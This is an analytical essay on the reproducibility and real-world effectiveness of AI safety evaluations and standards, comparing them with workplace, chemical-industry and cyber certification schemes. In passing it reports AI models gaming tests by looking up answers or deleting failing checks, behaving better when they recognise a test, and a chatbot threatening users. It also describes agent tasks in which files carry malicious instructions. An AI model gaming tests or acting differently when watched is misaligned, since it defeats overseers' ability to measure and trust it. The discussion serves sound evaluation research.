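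Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants translated 156 tasks, and the simulated tools the agents would use, from English into eight other languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others the request was innocent but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. Two agents attempted every task. Two other AI models and people who knew the language each judged whether the agents had behaved safely.

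One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the human verdicts on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient than the people. For example, when an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, people failed it because it had partly complied, but some judge models passed it because the harm was incomplete.

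Suppose a judge disagrees with people on a quarter of the tasks. If the judge is more lenient every time, an agent that people pass on 46% of tasks will score 71%. If the disagreements cancel out, the agent will score 46% from both, and a laboratory that compares only the totals will not notice that a quarter of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some insisted on a pass or fail for cases that others marked as impossible to judge. Running the test more carefully would not remove these differences, because the tasks did not say what counted as safe. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before testing starts.

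Singapore ran all the main tests in this part, once for each agent and language, and the other institutes mostly judged the results. The exercise therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how much judges agree, but it can't show how closely nine laboratories would agree if each ran the whole test.

The UK led the second part, on hacking skills. Institutes in the UK, the EU and Australia gave two open models 119 security puzzles from two public collections. They agreed on a common set-up and then each varied different settings, such as how random the model's output was or how much text it could produce. The choice of collection affected the success rate most. Greater randomness made one model worse but not the other, and doubling the text limit hardly helped either model. Even with the settings unchanged, each model solved about half of the puzzles in the larger collection on some but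 not all of its ten attempts, so a laboratory that tried each puzzle once would have reported a success rate that depended a good deal on luck.

Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts, apparently because the test computer couldn't download a file that anyone with a browser could. A search of the records found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Laboratories that used the same faulty puzzles would all have underestimated the models in the same way, and their matching results would have wrongly seemed to confirm each other.

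Since then, Korea and Singapore have run a smaller exercise, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, which Singapore AISI published in January 2026. The wider network has renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In July it issued its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside organisations that test models. Much of it turns lessons from the exercises into instructions. Testers should record the model's exact version, every setting and the company that hosts the model, because the same model can perform materially differently from one host to another. They should also repeat each question, keep full records and set aside some questions for the final score only.

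The guide advises everyone to score answers in the same way but lets testers adapt their prompts to the model when they want to measure the most it can do. This is sensible, because a laboratory that uses a poor prompt may wrongly conclude that a model can't help with an attack. But reproducibility can then conflict with the purpose of a safety test. If ten laboratories used the same poor prompt, they would agree closely on a score that was too low. Instead of fixing the prompt, a standard could fix the time and money testers must spend improving it, though skilled testers would still get more out of a model than others.

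One piece of the advice would make agreement harder to interpret. It has testers check whether a host is running a damaged version of the model by comparing their first results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This will catch real faults. But a laboratory that looks for errors only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to end up close to the developer's figure, and the results of several such laboratories are no longer independent of the developer's or of each other. Laboratories could avoid this by recording their first result before looking at anyone else's, and publishing it along with any corrected result.

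### Management systems

Certificates for a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 are some evidence that companies can follow its requirements, which is useful because some requirements turn out to be impossible to follow. But the certified companies' procedures never have to work together, so two companies can interpret a clause differently without causing a failure that would reveal the difference.

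Having two auditors independently examine the same companies would be something like a reproducibility test. But if each auditor passed 90% of companies at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). They would have to agree far more often than that, especially on which companies fail, to show that the standard has a definite meaning. Even perfect agreement would show only that auditors read the text in the same way.

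Governments can also agree more easily on management standards than on limits for the product. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, proposes that the US and China could begin with process standards, such as plans for responding to incidents, which would build trust and set a minimum level of safety. It leaves safety thresholds for the most capable models to countries with similar values and a similar appetite for risk. This is a practical way to start, but a management standard may gain broad support partly because it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

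Even practices that experts endorse differ in how much evidence supports them. In a consensus report with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. A company could truthfully report that it follows all ten, even though, according to the report, only some are well established and have interoperable tools. Others, especially those for several agents working together, are still being researched.

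### Reproducible tests of the wrong thing

The third joint exercise includes a score that would mislead even if every laboratory reproduced it. On the tasks about sensitive information, one agent was eight percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which judged the Farsi results, looked at what the agent had done and found that it often failed to operate its tools in Farsi, which is why it leaked less. The institute expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at using their tools in it. A laboratory that only reproduced the pass rate would have had no reason to suspect this.

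Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found the problem to be widespread. They sorted the tests by whether people already knew of the risk and understood it:

- 170 of them, or 81%, check only for known types of harm with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of requests for dangerous information.
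- 33 look for new forms of a risk that people already expect.
- Five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but that safety tests rarely consider, such as a model performing worse on data unlike its training data.
- Two can reveal kinds of behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

The sorting involves judgement, and another team might have grouped some tests differently, but hardly enough to change the overall result. Testing for known dangers is reasonable, but a model can do well on all of these tests and still be unsafe in a way they don't cover. Only 72 of the 210 sets come with a statement of which risks they leave out.

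A standards body would find it hard to correct this imbalance while insisting on reproducible results. A fixed list of questions is easy to repeat. If two laboratories let their experts probe a model freely for a week, they will find different faults, and the one that finds more may have had better experts. The European Commission's demand for reproducible tests in harmonised standards pushes committees towards the fixed list. A standard could ask for both kinds of test and base its pass mark only on the fixed one.

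Yu and colleagues also found that in 79% of cases, the main result is the proportion of answers that pass, so a mildly rude answer can count as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or similar grounds.

One simple suggested correction is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate, so the two scores look almost the same. In a large collection of real conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 involved hate. The model would therefore give a harmful answer about self-harm roughly once in 91,000 requests and a hateful one once in 15,000, about six times as often. This estimate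 is more useful to a regulator than the refusal rates alone, but it assumes that test questions resemble real ones, and it doesn't account for how much damage an answer about self-harm could do compared with a hateful one.

NAAIMES warns that testers who use automatic scoring may be tempted to measure whatever a program can mark, and advises them to compare a sample of automatic verdicts with human ones. It also lists ways models get high scores without doing the task, such as looking up the answers online or deleting the checks that their work fails. Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and may then behave better than in ordinary use, which would give every laboratory the same overly favourable result.

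The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more than agreement. As NAAIMES points out, an appendix requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible, and that they are valid both within the test and in conditions outside it. To show reproducibility, a developer can give its method to another laboratory. To show validity outside the test, it would need to know how its models have affected people after release, which it can't learn from the scores.

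### Shared failures

Several independent implementations of an Internet specification are useful partly because their makers are likely to make different mistakes. AI developers may be less independent than they appear. They train similar kinds of model on much of the same public text, use similar methods to make the models refuse harmful requests, and check them against many of the same public tests. Even if every developer has prepared for the known types of attack, a new type may work against all of their models.

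When several companies' coding agents repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, their programs failed together far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent. The experiment covered a single programming task, so it doesn't show how often safety measures would fail together.

The judge models in the third joint exercise are an example closer to AI safety. One was large and closed, the other smaller and open, yet both were generally more lenient than people. Both differed most from the human verdicts in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and both were stricter than people in Mandarin. The institutes had added the second judge for a more reliable view, but its results partly repeated those of the first. The similarity could also come from the human verdicts, because different people judged each language and an unusually strict annotator would make any two judge models look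 lenient. Totals for each language also can't show whether the models were wrong about the same tasks.

The difference matters a great deal for a standard that relies on a second check. If two judge models each miss 25% of unsafe actions and their errors are independent, both will miss about 6% of these actions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss about 16%. Somebody who knew only that the judges came from different companies could not tell which figure applied.

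Standards bodies could measure how much adopters' failures overlap before they count each adopter as separate evidence. They could run the same 1,000 attacks on two developers' models and compare which ones succeed, not just how many. If 50 attacks work on each model and the failures are independent, we would expect two or three in common. If 40 are the same, the second developer's result adds very little to the first. The testers would have to read the records of the shared failures, since some may come from a fault in the test, as happened when two models could not download the same file. They would also need to include attacks that neither developer had seen, because both have probably fixed the weaknesses that public tests reveal.

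## What would show that a safety standard reduces risk?

A safety standard reduces risk if the firms that follow it are safer than they would have been without it. Researchers can't observe the same firm with and without the standard at the same time, so they have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and a poor estimate can make a useless standard look very effective.

### Separating selection from effect

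Suppose a standard sets out how a firm should manage safety at work. The invented figures below show yearly injuries per 1,000 workers before and after some firms adopted it.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted the standard | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| All other firms | 60 | 51 | −15% |
| Other firms that started at 40 | 40 | 34 | −15% |

The adopters now have 41% fewer injuries than all other firms (30 against 51). Much of that gap exists because careful firms, which were already safer, were more willing to adopt the standard. The adopters' own injury rate fell 25%, from 40 to 30, but other firms also improved in those years, perhaps because they bought better machines. The fairest comparison is with the firms that started at the same rate as the adopters. Their rate fell from 40 to 34 without the standard, so the standard seems to have prevented about 12%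 of the injuries the adopters would otherwise have had.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in injuries at firms that adopt a standard with the change at similar firms that do not. It works only if injuries in both groups would have followed the same trend without the standard. A new director who cares about safety might replace a firm's dangerous machines and also apply for certification. Injuries would fall after certification, but they would have fallen anyway, and matching firms by size and industry won't reveal this. Firms may also adopt a standard after an unusually bad year, when the next year is likely to be better whatever they do.

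Researchers can be more confident about a standard's effect when someone other than the firm decides who adopts it and when. *Are management-based regulations effective?*, a study of just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants, uses rules that 14 states began to introduce in the 1990s, which required plants to review their production and plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Because the states decided, a plant manager's attitude to pollution did not determine whether the plant was covered. States that pass such rules may still differ from the others, for example in how closely their voters watch polluters. A regulator could avoid this problem by introducing a rule region by region in a random order, so that regions still waiting serve as a comparison.

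California's safety inspectors choose some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a US House committee.

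That experiment tested inspections, but the design would also suit a voluntary standard. A standards body can't order firms to adopt a standard, but it can offer free certification to a random half of them. Suppose 40% of the firms that get the offer adopt the standard, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that injuries are 3% lower across all the firms that got the offer, including those that didn't adopt the standard. The offer led an additional 30% of firms to adopt the standard, so the standard reduced injuries in those firms by about 10% (3% ÷ 0.3).

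### Certificates for safety at work

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a management-system standard for workplace safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it specified procedures for firms but set no limit on harm, so research on it is a useful guide to what AI management standards might achieve.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces. It found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate. To remove this selection effect, the study matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared their trends. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties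 by 24%.

*Prioritizing people* (2022), published by BSI, a company that sells certification, puts the number of certified workplaces at roughly 300 and calls the result conclusive proof. That claim is too strong, because the method cannot rule out that the result came from a new director who cared about safety. Employers also report workplace injuries themselves, and a firm that has just earned a certificate may record them differently.

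*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found no such benefit in Denmark. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, from 2010 to 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it, so certification itself had barely changed it. There was no reduction in reportable accidents overall either.

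Safer workplaces may have been keener to get the certificate. Or workplaces may have improved safety while preparing for the audit, in which case the standard did help, but too early for the study to detect. Dyreborg and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Two years is probably longer than most firms need to prepare, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely.

Comparisons at a single point in time are harder to interpret. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) matched certified and uncertified workplaces in South Korea using a 2021 survey. The certified workplaces had internal arrangements that favoured safety more, but the number of injuries and deaths did not differ significantly. An auditor who looked only at the arrangements would have thought the certified workplaces safer.

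Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found that certification improved safety relative to expected performance. It also appeared to raise sales growth, labour productivity and profitability. Better safety can save money, but when certification seems to improve so many measures at once, it may partly be a sign of good management.

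Two Canadian studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of firm. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 Ontario firms that had earned a safety certificate with 310 that had not. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by 28% more in the certified firms. The rate of injuries without lost time did not change. It should have risen if firms had merely reclassified injuries as minor, so this is some evidence that they had not. But the benefit was limited to construction, and Macpherson and colleagues warn that unmeasured differences between the two groups may explain part of it.

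In *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026) followed 1,680 participants for up to four years in another Ontario scheme, which began in November 2019, just before the pandemic. Participants' overall rate of injuries and illnesses that kept people off work was not statistically significantly lower than that of similar firms. With COVID-19 claims excluded, participants' rates were 9% lower in the group that joined first and 11% lower in the group that joined a year later. Manufacturers had the largest reduction, at 19%, while health care and construction firms showed no clear benefit.

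Excluding COVID-19 is reasonable because the scheme was not designed to control a virus, but the exclusion shows how much the answer can depend on which harms researchers count. The same question will arise for AI standards whenever a kind of incident occurs that their writers had not considered. It would be best for researchers to publish the list of outcomes before collecting the results.

### Responsible Care

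Responsible Care is the chemical industry's own programme for safety and the environment. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India had killed thousands and public opinion of the industry had collapsed. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year in a report signed by its chief executive. In the first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short. AI developers' safety frameworks resemble this arrangement in several ways, above all in that developers choose their own thresholds.

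King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined how pollution changed among members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They used a public register in which American plants must report their emissions of toxic chemicals, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and products. They found that dirtier firms were more likely to join, and that members then reduced their emissions no faster than other firms, and more slowly in the main models.

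King and Lenox qualify their finding that members did worse. It lost statistical significance when they compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left after the programme began. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported emissions more accurately than others. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after comparison of the members alone would have made the programme look successful.

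Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later examined both pollution and accidents, using instrumental variables to deal with selection. An instrumental variable affects the outcome only by affecting whether a firm joins. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), their instruments included whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They concluded that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was reducing its pollution by 4% a year.

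In the raw figures, member plants had more serious accidents than others (1.59 a year per 100 plants, against 1.12). Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, argue that this difference reflects which firms joined. The law already required firms to control certain hazardous air pollutants. Firms whose toxic emissions consisted mostly of these pollutants gave up little by promising to pollute less, so they were more likely to join. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of these pollutants as an instrument for membership, reasoning that equipment for cleaning fumes does not prevent falls or explosions. They estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

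That figure is probably too high. It implies that without the programme, 4.3% of member plants would have had an accident each year, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and firms with many hazardous pollutants may also run more dangerous processes. When the same researchers matched similar plants instead, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. Both methods suggest that the programme helped, but by very different amounts.

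If the programme did reduce accidents while pollution rose, the likely reason is money. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that preventing accidents lowers a firm's liability and insurance costs and often needs little more than managers' attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and brings the firm little benefit. An AI framework might similarly do more to prevent failures that embarrass the developer than harms to other people.

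In 2005 the association made certification by independent auditors compulsory. King and Lenox had suggested that well-informed outsiders might need to check members and punish those that did not comply. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members and non-members before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions.

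| Study | Years | Plants | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Members' toxic emissions | Fell no faster than others', perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Members' toxic emissions | 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Members' serious accidents | 69% fewer |
| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | Accidents after compulsory certification | No significant change |
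| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 821 | Emissions after compulsory certification | No discernible change |

Failing to detect an effect on accidents is weak evidence that certification does nothing, because accidents are rare. Suppose 1.5% of plants have one each year and certification reduces this to 1.2%, a fall of a fifth. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall, researchers would need about 23,000 plant-years in each group. Li and colleagues had 10,315 in total. In an earlier paper, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), Li, Khanna and Vidovic also looked at the programme itself from 1995 to 2010 and no longer found a significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the benefit may have come mainly from early members, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

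Audits may also do little if firms pay the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors (*Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Anyone judging the rules by these reports would have concluded that they worked very well. Researchers therefore need a measure of harm that neither the firm nor its auditor controls.

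### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British scheme that certifies organisations with basic defences against common cyberattacks. The NCSC, the UK's national cyber security agency, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely than others to make a claim on cyber insurance. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. A UK government speech about the scheme's first ten years presented such data as proof that the scheme works.

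Insurance claims are better evidence than the number of certificates, because they record actual losses. But comparing claims from certified and uncertified organisations doesn't separate the effect of certification from differences in which organisations get certified. Suppose careful organisations make a claim once in 200 years and careless ones once in 10 years, and certification doesn't change either rate. If 98% of certified organisations are careful and only 10% of the others are, certified organisations will still claim 92% less often.

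That would be extreme selection, so some of the gap probably comes from the defences. People who receive free insurance with a certificate may also forget that they have it, which would lower their claims without making them safer. But even if half of the certified organisations' losses never led to a claim, the gap would still be 84%. The data are therefore encouraging, but a government can't use them to estimate how many attacks it would prevent by making the scheme compulsory, since that would bring in the careless organisations.

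Several large banks, including Barclays and NatWest, have agreed with the NCSC to promote the scheme among their suppliers, and one of them could run a better test. It could randomly assign its suppliers to three groups, require certificates from one more group each year, and compare losses in the groups that already had to comply with losses in those still waiting. It would have to count all security incidents, not just insurance claims, and collect the data in the same way from every supplier.

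### What we know about AI frameworks

There is no evidence of this kind yet that AI developers' safety frameworks reduce risk. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons to be uncertain about how well they work. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. Frameworks depend heavily on tests before release, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Evidence about the risks also emerges slowly while the systems improve quickly. Systematic data on how often harms happen and how serious they are remain limited, even for harms that are already common, such as AI-assisted scams and blackmail.

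The OHSAS study would be hard to repeat with AI developers even if better data existed. There are too few developers, and those without a framework mostly build weaker models, so they are poor matches for those with one. Comparing a developer before and after it adopts a framework doesn't help much either, because it may release a far more capable model soon afterward. If incidents then increase, the framework may still have prevented many others.

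Insurance data exist for Cyber Essentials but not yet for AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain that most losses caused by AI agents would fall under existing policies for cyberattacks, professional errors and general liability. These policies don't mention AI, and their premiums don't account for it, so insurers can't easily tell whether customers with good safeguards lose less. The technology also changes so fast that last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in more AI insurance, but the 37 authors also include people from universities, insurers and AI developers.

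Trout and colleagues propose that insurers share a database of incidents and use test scores to help set prices until they have enough data on losses. The database would help show whether a standard reduces risk if it also covered firms that don't follow the standard. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries. If only certified firms had to report incidents, researchers would have no comparison group.

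The best place to start is probably the companies that use AI agents, because there are thousands of them. Their customers could introduce a standard in random order, as the banks could with Cyber Essentials. Developers can also experiment on individual safeguards. A developer that needs several weeks to switch on a new misuse filter for all its accounts could choose the order at random and compare confirmed misuse in accounts with and without it. That would measure the filter's effect on common kinds of misuse, but it would provide much less evidence about disasters.

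### Why rare disasters resist this method

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of no disaster in *n* system-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Statisticians set this chance to 5% to find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *pn* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

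To show that the rate is below one in 1,000 system-years, we would therefore need about 3,000 system-years without a disaster. If 12 developers had each run one system for three years without a disaster, that would be 36 system-years, and the true rate could still be as high as 8% a year. A single disaster would raise the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so we would need roughly 4,700 system-years.

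That only sets a limit on what the rate could be. To show that a standard reduces the rate, we would have to compare systems that follow it with systems that don't. If the standard halved the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 system-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Counting every copy of a model as a separate trial is a quick way to reach these numbers only if the copies fail independently. Suppose 3,000 companies each run an agent built on the same model for a year without a disaster. If the danger is a flaw in that model, all the copies share it, and the year counts as little more than one trial. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers.

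The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same. Developers replace their models within months, and the new models can do things the old ones could not. A clean record with a model too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon is almost no evidence about a model that can. The target for critical aircraft systems, one failure in a billion hours, would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation to demonstrate this way, so aircraft engineers rely on other evidence about the design and its parts.

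### Near misses, tests of safeguards and safety cases

Near misses are events that could have caused a disaster but did not, such as an AI agent starting to delete a hospital's records before somebody stops it. They happen much more often than disasters, so researchers can see sooner whether a standard reduces them.

A standard may mostly prevent near misses that were unlikely to become disasters. Suppose that 300 near misses a year consist of 280 simple mistakes, each with a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, and 20 serious failures, each with a one in ten chance. We would expect 2.28 disasters a year, two of them from the serious failures. A standard that prevents 200 of the simple mistakes cuts near misses by two-thirds but disasters by only 9%. Sorting near misses by cause helps, because measures against one kind may do nothing about another. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note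 that chemical plants prevent falls with guards, but prevent explosions by detecting a build-up of pressure.

Near misses also depend on people's willingness to report them. Weeks before the 2010 blowout of BP's oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, 46% of the drilling crew members who answered a survey felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A good standard would remove that fear, so the number of reported near misses would rise even as the work became safer. Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on the one that NASA runs for aviation. It would help developers learn from each other, but researchers could measure trends better by counting incidents in automatic records.

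Another substitute is to test safeguards one at a time. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests, a filter checks its answers and a monitoring team reviews suspicious accounts. Each of these misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5% of attacks use a trick that defeats all three, at least 50 in 1,000 succeed. Testers therefore have to run each attack against the whole system, and the result still depends on whether they thought of the attacks a real adversary would use.

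A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and the car industry and health care have since adopted it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks and that the UK's AI Security Institute has drafted templates.

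For example, a developer might claim that its model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. It could support this with narrower claims: the model refuses nearly all such requests, a filter catches most of the rest, and nobody can steal the model and remove its protections. Each claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence is sufficient. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part of the argument, even though no disaster has happened.

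Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering, think that safety cases for AI often leave out important steps. In one template, test evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A model that fails a set of hacking puzzles may still be dangerous, since the puzzles might be faulty or the testers unskilled. They object that developers mostly write safety cases just before release, and in effect call a model safe because they could not find a problem. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its hazards throughout its design, and firing birds at it is only one of many checks.

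They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the firm had already decided. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the related criticism that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of arguing for a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system is retired. This is a good answer if the developer lets the evidence change its plans, which outsiders can check only if they see earlier versions of the argument.

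The usual reason for bringing safety cases to AI is that other dangerous industries use them, but this doesn't show that they prevent accidents. To test that, researchers would need the same kind of comparison as for OHSAS 18001, and they would again have too few disasters to compare.

The narrower claims in a safety case can be checked sooner. If a safety case assumes that a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests, the developer can have independent experts review a random sample of the requests that the filter let through each month. If they find that it misses one in 50, the argument has failed and the developer has to repair the filter or restrict the model. A standard could require developers to state such figures before release and publish the results afterwards. Regulators could then compare the predictions with the results, at least for the hazards that the developers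 had thought to include.

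## Should an AI safety standard be issued before there is evidence that it works?

For some hazards, a standards body that waited for proof would never publish a standard. Researchers can compare injuries across thousands of workplaces, but they can't observe enough disasters to learn whether a rule against AI-assisted biological weapons works. The practical dispute is over how much a standards body may ask of companies while the evidence is poor, and how much legal weight a government may give the standard.

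### The case for acting early

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI, and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported a sudden rise in such appeals to evidence, many of them from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting the bar for evidence too high makes it harder to get any. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and a clean record can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. At 95% confidence,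 nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch, and the same reasoning applies to a record without AI disasters.

Casper and colleagues also describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, promoting biased research and then calling for more study. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign, later broke with the company, and called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

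The pace of AI is another reason not to wait. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year study of a standard, and the study's results would describe the older agents.

But rapid AI progress is also a reason not to issue standards early. A standard written for this year's agents will be as out of date in two years as the study would have been, and ISO's five-year review would come after 15 doublings. Rapid progress therefore favours early publication only if the standards body can revise the text quickly, or if the requirement doesn't depend on what the model can do. For example, a duty to report incidents would go out of date much more slowly than a list of test questions.

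The comparison with tobacco assumes that the industry wants no rules. Some AI companies may prefer an early standard that they helped to write, especially if it helps them show that they comply with the law. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* accepts much of the comparison but points out that some leading figures in AI talk openly about the dangers. One cynical explanation is that they want regulators to rely on AI companies for guidance, which would give the companies more control over their own oversight. Corporate influence is a reason to look closely at who writes a standard, whether it is issued early or late.

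Supporters of early standards can also argue that adoption produces evidence. Trout and colleagues have a good precedent in the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled medical malpractice claims to develop best practices that helped to sharply reduce deaths. However, that project had records of harm. Websites used P3P for years without producing such records, until researchers went looking for them. A law that makes everybody adopt a standard on the same day also leaves researchers without a comparison group.

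### Rules that produce information

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules generate information. Their 15 suggestions include registering models with the government, reporting incidents and having outsiders assess risks.

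This is convincing for rules that make information public, but it doesn't justify every management-system standard, even though these also regulate process. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to assess its risks, but the records normally stay with the firm and its auditor, so researchers might learn nothing more about harm even if many firms were certified. Casper and colleagues rely on two further measures to keep developers' documents accurate. Developers would publish redacted versions, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.

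Written records may get worse if a standard requires a log of risks and nobody outside checks it. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help an opponent in court. For the same reason, a cautious lawyer will want the log to be short.

### The case for waiting

Casper and colleagues criticise, among others, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, who wrote that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should have known about these ties, but the omission doesn't refute the article's argument. Both groups wanted incident reporting and monitoring, and they differ mainly over what regulators should require now.

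A year later, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposed that AI's leading research conference organise the search for scientific agreement. Bommasani concedes that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and wants scientists to pursue them aggressively so that governments don't have to act without them.

A standard that firms can ignore commits nobody to much. Once contracts, certificates and a legal presumption refer to it, it becomes hard to withdraw, and bad practice can survive for years. The retailer TJX, for example, was still using WEP wireless encryption after IEEE had replaced it. AI models are replaced quickly, which helps, but the auditors, consultants and forms that grow up around a standard last longer than any model.

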